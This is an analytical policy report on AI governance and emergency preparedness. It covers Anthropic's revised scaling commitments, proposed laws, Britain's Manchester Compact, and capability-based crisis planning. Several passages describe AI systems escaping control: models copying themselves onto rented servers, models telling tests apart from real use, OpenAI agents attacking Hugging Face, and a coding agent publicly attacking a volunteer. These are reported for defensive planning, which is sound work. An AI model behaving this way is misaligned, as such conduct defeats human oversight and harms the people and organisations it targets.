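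### Fixed triggers and continuing judgement

A fixed trigger is harder to evade than a promise to use good judgement, but its designers may choose the wrong trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done or nearly done these things, so the post argues that companies should pause now. One could also conclude that the trigger was poorly chosen, because a model can behave deceptively in a test without being able to cause a catastrophe.

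Anthropic made this kind of correction to its own policy. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the first version treated an AI's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them, and made it a trigger for further evaluation instead. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold.

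Practical problems led to some of these changes. Anthropic (2026) admitted on its policy page that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The first policy also called for a sixfold safety margin, measured by model scale, between the point at which tests raised an alarm and the point of danger, but the company found that it could not estimate such a margin with confidence.

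These are reasonable grounds for revising a policy. But a company under commercial pressure may find fault with each trigger as its models approach it, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has learned something or is making excuses.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) argues that measures such as tighter access, independent review or suspension should start automatically when a public body sees certain capabilities or patterns of incidents. This is firmer than the compulsory reviews that Sarma and colleagues recommended for RAND. Xavier has not tested the framework, but automatic action makes sense for steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. A department can restrict a system for a week and restore it if the alarm was false. Stopping a national AI programme is a much larger decision, and officials should make it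 themselves, preferably under a rule that puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

### What Anthropic now promises

Under its first policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company replaced the policy two weeks later.

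Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it said, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

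The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, some future models might replace the rare specialists needed to invent a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that any company with such a model protect it even against well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself promises safeguards at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use. So the company says openly that it may do less than it believes safety requires.

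The policy makes any promise to delay depend on what rivals are doing. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy makes no specific promise for the case in the last row of this table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
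| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those rivals' safety, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Rivals are close behind and at least one is careless | To "strongly consider" a pause |

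A close race is likely to produce the situation in the last row. Even when every rival is careful, Anthropic may lack evidence of it. Suppose it has four rivals and an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting strong evidence about all four is 41%. As a remedy, a September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked all the leading companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify.

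The revision badly damaged trust. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic's point about rivals is serious, but it was just as true when the company made the original promise in 2023.

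Later events were more favourable to Anthropic. In November 2026 the company announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company can evidently slow down without a binding trigger. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it whenever it likes, so the decision is better evidence of how its present managers behave than of how the policy would restrain their successors.

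### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

If-then commitments ease the dilemma by letting people agree on a response now and leave the timing to later evidence. Somebody must still decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose that ten of every 100 new models have a dangerous capability, and that a test detects nine of the ten but also flags 18 of the 90 safe models. Only a third of the 27 flagged models are dangerous, and companies will correctly complain that most alarms are false. But only one of the 73 models that pass is dangerous. If regulators demanded proof before acting on an alarm, they might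 allow the release of many of the nine dangerous models that the test detected.

Tests may also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. If the test in this example detected only five of the ten dangerous models, the share of dangerous models among those that passed would rise from 1.4% to 6.5%. Waiting for a clear positive result would then be riskier, even though the models were no more dangerous.

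One way to act early is to start with rules that produce evidence. Disclosure rules cost comparatively little, and what companies disclose can help legislators write stricter rules later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took this approach. In 2025 his company supported laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that required developers to disclose their safety practices. In 2026 he argued that the risks were now clear and that advanced models should undergo technical testing, as aircraft do.

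In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky recommended releasing early versions of safety measures and improving them, as companies do with AI products. This approach suits voluntary policies better than laws, which are harder to correct because a legislature may not return to the subject for years.

### Checking compliance and setting a review date

Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review its risk reports. They judge whether a report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic selects these experts, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Another outside body checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The policy gives none of these reviewers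 the power to stop a release. A government that wanted stronger checks could appoint the reviewers itself and give them that power.

A review date matters because thresholds go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In the July version, the company decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

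Anthropic revises its policy whenever it chooses. Xavier recommends that public bodies review theirs every three or six months, looking at incidents, near misses and changes in what the models can do unaided. Legislators also need to decide what happens if a review date passes and nobody acts. If the rule then expires, its opponents can end it just by causing delay. If it continues unchanged, it may end up regulating the wrong systems. For a rule against catastrophic harm, it is safer to make the basic duty permanent and let a regulator update the technical thresholds.

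### Amodei's outline for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law for the companies with the most advanced AI. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, but he thinks companies must now slow down enough to proceed safely.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises the five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training an advanced model or using it internally, not only at release. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do in banks. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The law would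 set capability thresholds that a company could pass only if its safety and security had kept up.

The last part is a legally binding if-then commitment. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar, with shared limits on AI capability that companies could exceed only after proving their safeguards work. A compulsory rule would address Anthropic's complaint about careless rivals, at least within the United States.

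The waiting period would apply to any significantly more capable model, whether or not a test had found a danger. This avoids arguments about how to interpret test results, but officials would have to define "significantly more capable", and the delay would achieve little unless somebody used it to study the model. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, which would be a real sacrifice when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself.

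David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but start-ups cannot, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, a company with $65 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.03% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%.

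Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt at first, but the objection may grow stronger with time. If the law defined the frontier by a fixed level of capability, small companies would reach it as costs fell. If it covered only the best models of the day, small companies would stay exempt even after their models could help make weapons. Safety advocates already worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. A better law would base testing requirements on what a model can do and reduce the cost for small developers, perhaps by paying for the tests.

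Another objection is about who should decide how fast AI advances. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The November outline partly addresses this concern because it would let the government block training and releases. Its provisions would also affect Anthropic differently. Audit costs fall hardest on smaller competitors, while a waiting period most hinders whichever company has the strongest model. Legislators should therefore be most suspicious of the details of auditing and licensing, and should get drafts of them from people who don't work for AI companies.

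### Britain's Manchester Compact

An international agreement could bind developers whom a national law cannot reach, but it usually takes longer to negotiate and is less detailed. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government will seek agreement on common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

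The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for this agreement, which it calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and be kept from bad actors.

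The compact names a harm, AI that improves itself beyond human control, and identifies developers as the people who can prevent it, but the later steps are mostly missing. The guardrails do not define a dangerous capability, or specify what a government must do when one appears or what happens to a country that ignores the guardrails. Rival governments can sign vague principles more easily, but each can then claim to be following them already. Much depends on the proposed standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

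The diplomacy will be hard. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on reporting by *Politico*, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. If the talks fail, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither an agreement nor a law. Drafting the domestic bill during the negotiations would reduce that risk and force officials to settle definitions that the compact also needs.

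Others want a treaty with firm triggers. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes that the most powerful countries promise to act if AI systems reach agreed red lines, and verify one another's compliance. But countries might race to the edge of danger and find they couldn't stop. Setting the triggers well short of the danger would help, though Anthropic's trouble with its sixfold margin suggests that negotiators would struggle to decide how far short is enough.

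### Getting a proposal adopted

A well-designed rule needs someone in power to take it up. This is more likely if officials already know the people who wrote it and can find a finished draft when events make the subject urgent.

Personal contact helped if-then commitments spread. Karnofsky spent most of the first year discussing the idea privately and encouraging companies to adopt it before he wrote his public introduction to it. Berger and Oehlsen list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR, the Carnegie Endowment and a British government department among those who developed it. Their foundation funded some of the policy work of this kind that it admired. Such a network can spread a proposal quickly, but its members may share blind spots. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he announced the Manchester Compact. Officials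 in his position should also hear from people with no stake in an AI company.

A dramatic event can win support for a policy when argument alone has not. The US Republican congressman Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan eventually joined him, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had motivated her. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as the product of months of intense negotiation. Trahan's concern about Mythos could help the bill because the negotiators already had a proposal she could support. LawAI wants legislation soon because, without it, the government may use powers that nobody designed for advanced AI and that give the affected company no fair hearing.

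Attention does not guarantee a law. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new legislation, only a voluntary accord the companies had signed at the White House. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a better opportunity to legislate in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though President Trump may still resist.

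When attackers, apparently using AI tools, struck the Department for Work and Pensions in 2026, the British government was already preparing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill requires essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it did not cover government services. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment that commits them only to review whether it should. A team that had already worked out the cost and wording of that extension could have offered ministers a rule to adopt instead of a review.

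## Planning how a government would respond to an AI emergency

Even good rules will not prevent every accident or attack, so a government has to decide in advance who would act in an AI emergency, what legal powers they would have and whom they would call. Because it cannot write a detailed plan for every emergency, it also needs a way to choose what to prepare.

### Why ranking risks works badly for AI

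Governments usually choose which emergencies to plan for with a risk register, a list that ranks threats by how likely they are and how much damage they would do. This works for floods, because records show how often rivers overflow, but there are no such records for AI emergencies. Suppose officials expect a flood costing £2 billion about once in 20 years, an average loss of £100 million a year. An AI emergency might cost £100 billion, and experts might put its yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Its average loss would then be between £10 million and £1 billion a year, so it could rank far below the flood or far above it, depending on which expert the officials believe.

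*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's risk register can miss an AI emergency. The assessment behind the register needs a likelihood for every risk, and it treats AI as a chronic pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. It also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. A danger that experts expect in 2030 might therefore stay off the list until 2028, which could be too late to pass a law and train people to use it. Even a correct ranking does not guarantee a useful plan. Pandemic influenza topped the register for years before Covid, but the plans did not suit a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

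Capability-based planning, which armed forces and emergency agencies already use, starts from what a government must be able to do. Planners imagine many different emergencies and ask what each would require. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud servers, someone would have to notice, and some agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to make the cloud company disconnect the servers. Officials can work this out without knowing how likely the emergency is. If many emergencies call for the same power, that power is probably worth having, whichever emergency happens.

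### How the 2026 pilot worked

Mengesha and four other researchers in a programme run by Arcadia Impact tried this method on AI in August 2026. They chose four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological dangers and cyber dangers.

Within each class, the team varied three yes-or-no features, which gave eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether only a few actors had the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had begun to improve itself. For cyber dangers, they were whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had the AI, and whether the AI acted without a person's approval. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and took the most severe if several fitted. The library has just under 30 scenarios, so a few of the 32 combinations have no scenario.

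This procedure makes it harder to fill a list of scenarios with versions of the same emergency. American planners once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the resulting list heavily emphasized capabilities for dealing with that threat. Another team might still choose other features and find other needs, but critics can see which choices the planners made.

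The researchers then listed 65 response capabilities, meaning things a government can do in a crisis. They wrote each one as an action on a target. "Contain" applied to "compute", for instance, means that the government can cut off a dangerous AI system's computing power. For every pair of capability and scenario, a rater first answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

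- **Applicable:** Does the emergency create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- **Necessary:** Would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could take its place?

The rater then scores the action from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and on side effects. For effectiveness, 1 means the action makes no noticeable difference and 3 means it changes the course of the crisis. For side effects, 1 means the only downside is the money and effort spent, and 3 means the action does harm lasting for years or hurts people whom the emergency barely threatened. The scores are separate because an action can be both effective and very damaging. For example, shutting down every data centre in a country might stop a rogue AI, but hospitals that rely on them would be unable to operate.

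Timing can change a rating completely. Disconnecting servers may end the crisis an hour after a model escapes but achieve nothing once the model has spread to 30 countries. Raters therefore go through the scenario in order and stop at the first moment when the action is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.

### Counting no-regret capabilities

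A no-regret capability helps in many futures without doing serious damage. Mengesha and colleagues measure this by counting the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores at most 2 for side effects.

The table below applies their rule to three capabilities and four scenarios, using invented ratings. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is side effects. A dash means the capability is not applicable.

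| Response capability | Model copies itself to rented servers | AI-run attack on hospitals | AI-designed pathogen | Coup using AI weapons | No-regret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the responsible agencies together | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Shut down data centres | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | – | 2, 3 | 1 |
| Block orders for dangerous DNA | – | – | 3, 1 | – | 1 |

Bringing agencies together counts in three scenarios but not in the coup, because the plotters may run some of those agencies. Shutting down data centres would help in three scenarios but counts in only one, because in the other two it would cut off hospitals or leave citizens unable to communicate.

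A government that wanted only decisive measures could instead require an effectiveness score of 3 and a side-effects score of at most 2. Bringing agencies together would then drop from first place to last, with a count of zero against one for each of the other two measures. Under the no-regret rule, measures that help modestly in many emergencies rank above those that help decisively in a few.

The rule can mislead planners in two ways. The first is that it counts every scenario equally. If someone added three more pathogen scenarios to the table, the count for blocking DNA orders could rise from one to four, although the world would be no more dangerous. Leaving out probabilities avoids an argument about forecasts, but it gives whoever compiles the library a good deal of influence over the results. Planners can reduce this problem by also reporting the counts for each class of threat.

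A "no-regret" capability can also be expensive. If its only downside is its price, it gets the best possible score for side effects, however high that price is. A government could spend billions on one and never use it. Officials can use the count to make a shortlist, but they still have to compare prices.

The deployable gate helps with that comparison. If ministers could bring the right agencies together within hours without preparation, the budget should go first to something they could not improvise.

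### What the pilot found

The researchers rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They describe the results as illustrative and are not strongly committed to the ranking.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule tried. If a full study confirmed this, a government could begin with coordination before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive measures. Mobilising institutions was decisive in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use was decisive in 32%, more than any other capability.

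Coordination may have scored well partly because it is described so broadly. Almost any emergency calls for "mobilising institutions", whereas few call for cutting off computing power. Coordination is still a reasonable place to start, because naming a lead agency takes very little effort. But even a perfectly coordinated government would fail if it had no means of containing the AI.

Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 worked would be 28%. At 99% each, it would be 89%. A government that filled the gaps in its capabilities one by one might therefore see little benefit until it had filled nearly all of them.

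The figure of 12 could be too low, because the team had not yet rated the other 52 capabilities and some of those may be necessary too. It could also be too high, because a yes-or-no gate leaves no room for partial success, and a real government might limit the damage with only some of the 12.

The team also compared what each class of emergency required with what a competent government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological dangers and 36% for cyber dangers, where health and security agencies already do some of the work. This is a plausible reason to begin with loss of control and concentration of power. The raters imagined a generic government, so their ratings can't be used to determine what any particular country lacks.

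The results also depend on fast progress in AI. The researchers checked their scenario library against the Government Office for Science's five futures for 2030. Every scenario could happen in at least two of the futures, sometimes in a weaker form, but most fit Take-Off far better than Slow Burn. If progress stalls, much of the need for these capabilities will disappear or arrive later.

Finishing the study would take a lot of expert time. The 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 pairs, and an expert who rated them all would make up to 9,100 judgements. The researchers suggest dividing the pairs among experts, with some overlap to measure agreement. They also tried using language models as raters, but want to check the models' ratings against experts' ratings before relying on them.

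### Plans that cover one threat in detail

Plans for a single threat come closer than a list of capabilities to showing an official what to do on the first morning of an emergency. RAND published an outline of a loss-of-control response plan in October 2025, a month after the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported on the UK's preparedness for AI security incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) looked for gaps in the US federal government's preparedness. Mengesha and colleagues point out that each of these covers one class of threat in depth but not the others.

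Planners preparing for a loss of control over AI first have to ask whether any response could succeed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. An emergency plan is useful only for the first kind. For the second, money has to be spent beforehand on resilience, by reducing the number of systems a hostile AI could attack. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) likewise recommends better protection for model weights and algorithms, which has to be in place before any emergency.

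Planners also need to know which warning signs to watch for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators. According to the institute's *Q&A* on the paper, people would probably lose control of AI gradually and then suddenly. If so, a plan that takes effect only once the loss becomes sudden would miss the best time to act.

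Wasil and colleagues give the fullest account of how information reaches the people who can act on it. They worked through three emergencies: an AI system that speeds up its own development and escapes control, a foreign state that steals a model's weights, and a publicly released model that helps people make biological weapons after someone finds a way around its safeguards. In each case a government has to detect the threat, alert senior officials and respond.

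A warning about an AI emergency may not reach anyone who will act on it. An employee of an AI company may see the danger but not know whom to tell, and a junior official who receives the warning may not know where to send it. A senior official may dismiss it, because it isn't obvious why an AI system that is good at AI research threatens national security. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews with researchers at the leading companies, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors who work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

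For the escaping AI, they also describe the first 48 hours, when the government should halt the system's development, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. For the other two emergencies, they put nearly all their effort into prevention, because nobody can take back leaked weights.

The federal reporting rules they hoped to strengthen came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. State rules now partly fill the gap. California has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York will from January 2027. In July 2026, two congressmen introduced a bill that would let the federal government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). Meanwhile, the White House was privately working out safety measures with AI companies, an approach lawmakers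 called "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

The United States has had a general plan for serious cyberattacks since 2016. In *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Matthews describes a draft update from December 2024 that sorts incidents into six levels, from white for trivial incidents to black for imminent threats to essential infrastructure, the government's stability or American lives. Officials could use the plan for an AI-run attack on a power grid. But it ranks incidents by their expected consequences, so an AI that had escaped but not yet done anything might reach only yellow, the third-lowest level.

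The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face exposed a weakness in relying on AI companies for warnings. According to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its agents were responsible. An official who interviewed OpenAI's researchers that week would not have learned of the attack. Warning systems also need to take reports from victims, who may notice an attack first without knowing that an AI company is involved.

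### Deciding when an incident is an emergency

The European officials in RAND's exercises lost time because their governments had no agreed threshold for a crisis. Gomez, Harré and colleagues developed one for international use in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (April 2026). It uses eight criteria to decide whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, alert other countries, or discard it.

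The first two criteria are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within scope. The third covers three events that call for immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt: an AI system helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of its system. World Health Organization rules similarly require notification of even a single case of smallpox.

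For any other incident, officials check whether it shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if so, assess them together. They then consider how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is permanent. They use the last criterion to catch near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases, most of them well documented. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard. Grouping related incidents affected how severe they were rated. At its peak, the Grok chatbot was producing about 6,700 sexualised images of people without their consent every hour. One such image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but millions together rate 4 or 5.

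The test also showed how much the decision to escalate depends on judgement. When the team used numerical definitions of severity, the Grok case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm. The team escalated it because of the combined harm, and another group of assessors might not have. The people who designed the criteria also ran the test, and Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

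One discarded case was an alleged plot, which Indian authorities had disrupted, to use the poison ricin. The first criterion excluded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring that confirmation may be sensible for an international AI body, but it would be dangerous in a national emergency plan. A health ministry facing a new pathogen should act at once and find out later whether AI helped to design it.

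Existing laws often apply only after harm is confirmed. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief may have passed the weights on. Companies will usually be the first to see such a theft and have little incentive to report it, so Gomez and colleagues argue that reporting should be mandatory. An emergency plan also needs its own trigger that applies before harm is confirmed.

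"Loss of control" also needs a tighter definition. OpenAI went several days without noticing what its agents were doing, which seems to qualify. Yet Gomez and colleagues rated an incident as only an alert when a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work, although nobody could identify the agent's operator. A government could settle such cases with a rule that officials can check, such as declaring an emergency if a developer cannot locate and stop its system within an hour.

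Slow, widespread harm needs a different kind of trigger. OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If any such harm counted as an emergency, there would always be one. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Officials would likewise respond to an abnormal rise in harm from AI. They cannot do so until companies measure these harms in the same way and report them continuously.

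### The power to shut a system down

Once officials have declared an emergency, they need the legal power to respond. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's recommendations for Britain included emergency powers, incident reporting and a national strategy, as Whittaker explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

In May 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government close data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators would get notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. A data centre would need monitoring and other safety measures before it reopened, according to TechRound.

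The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI in September. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) reported the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC.

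That is a good argument against relying on a shutdown to deal with a model that runs abroad, but a weaker one against having the power at all. If a rogue system were attacking British hospitals from servers in Britain, disconnecting those servers could limit the damage even if copies survived in other countries. Without the power, a British minister would be as unsure whether they could do this as the players were in Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercise.

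A shutdown can also hurt the country that orders it. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology. Before ordering a shutdown, officials would want a list of the public services that run on each large data centre or AI model, and a way to keep those services going without it. An order that named particular servers and expired after a few days would do less harm than one that closed a whole site indefinitely.

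In October the government tabled its own amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help officials understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, but it leaves the details to later regulations. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections could help the government spot dangers earlier and learn from incidents, but someone would still need authority to act in the first hours of a crisis.

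A response plan also needs to make someone responsible for learning from incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that American companies notify a government agency of incidents, and that the agency then help change the company's security and safety procedures. Without a step like this, a government could contain the same failure repeatedly without fixing its cause.

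### A minimum plan

A government can start with one page for each class of threat. The page needs a lead body, a legal power, a list of contacts and a date for review. Here is an invented example for a model that copies itself onto rented servers:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lead body | The national cyber agency, with the interior ministry as deputy |
| Legal power | A minister may order a cloud company to disconnect named servers for 72 hours, and a judge reviews the order within that time |
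| Contacts | Duty officers at AI developers, cloud companies, hospitals, power companies and allied governments |
| Review date | 1 June and 1 December, and within two weeks of any serious incident |

The plan for each crisis should name the lead body first, because agencies that share a problem may each wait for another to act. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for every class of crisis, and if possible the specific office within it, which they consider nearly free. The choice matters most for crises involving the concentration of power, because the usual lead might be part of the plot. The page for those crises should also name a second body that does not answer to the first, such as a court or a parliamentary committee.

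The entry for legal power should cite a specific law. If none exists, the page should say so, and the lead body should draft one now that sets out who signs an order, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal. Officials who discover the gap during a crisis will have to choose between acting unlawfully and waiting.

Wasil and colleagues want emergency plans to include simple flowcharts of what to do and contact details for officials at AI companies, computing providers and national security agencies. The contact details go out of date fastest. The lead body can test them by calling every number on a Sunday night and counting how many people answer who have the authority to disconnect a system.

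Scheduled reviews keep the plan from becoming outdated as threats change. In the United States, scenarios from the mid-2000s that focused heavily on terrorism were still shaping the country's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. AI changes faster, so a review every six months is reasonable. Officials should also agree on events that would trigger an earlier review, such as the release of a model that can copy itself to other computers unaided.

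## Tracing whether the work changed a decision

A ministry may adopt a think tank's emergency plan because the think tank persuaded it, or because its own officials were about to write much the same plan. The think tank's work made a difference only in the first case, but the two cases look alike from outside.

In an invented example, a think tank publishes a report that defines a loss-of-control incident as one in which a developer cannot find and stop its AI system within an hour. Eight months later, a legislator introduces a bill with the same definition. The drafters might have taken the definition from somebody else or settled on it before they opened the report, but the think tank will want to tell its funders that it changed the law.

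Evaluators have two main methods for assessing such claims. In contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne introduced in 1999, they build an account of how a change came about and what part a particular project played in it. In process tracing, which comes from political science, they test rival explanations of a single event against the evidence. Neither method needs a comparison group, so both can be used to study one-off events such as the passage of a law.

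### Checking one claim

The evaluator begins by writing out the theory of change. A practitioner writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, called this step the one non-negotiable part of an evaluation. In the example, the think tank sends its report to a legislator's aide, the aide reads it and puts the definition into a draft, and a committee keeps it there. A think tank that writes this account from memory will tend to give its own report too central a role. The World Bank's evaluators recommend first describing how the change happened, then asking where the project fits in.

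The next job is to date each step, preferably from documents written at the time. Dates make it easy to rule out explanations. If the aide circulated the definition in March and the think tank first showed anyone its report in April, the report was not the source.

The evaluator then lists rival explanations. Another group may have proposed the same definition, a foreign law may already have contained it, or a recent accident may have made it obvious. Each deserves as much investigation as the favoured explanation. An evaluator who interviews ten people about the report and nobody about the foreign law will probably conclude that the report mattered.

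Useful documents include successive drafts of the bill, emails, officials' diaries and consultation responses. Interviews should cover people who opposed the bill and people with no connection to the think tank. It helps to ask where the definition came from before mentioning the report, since an official who hears its title first may agree out of politeness that it was helpful.

After gathering the evidence, the evaluator tests each explanation. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) lists the five conditions that Mayne set for a contribution claim. The theory of change has to be plausible, people must have carried out the planned activities, and evidence must confirm the main steps. The evaluator must also account for other influences and disprove the rival explanations.

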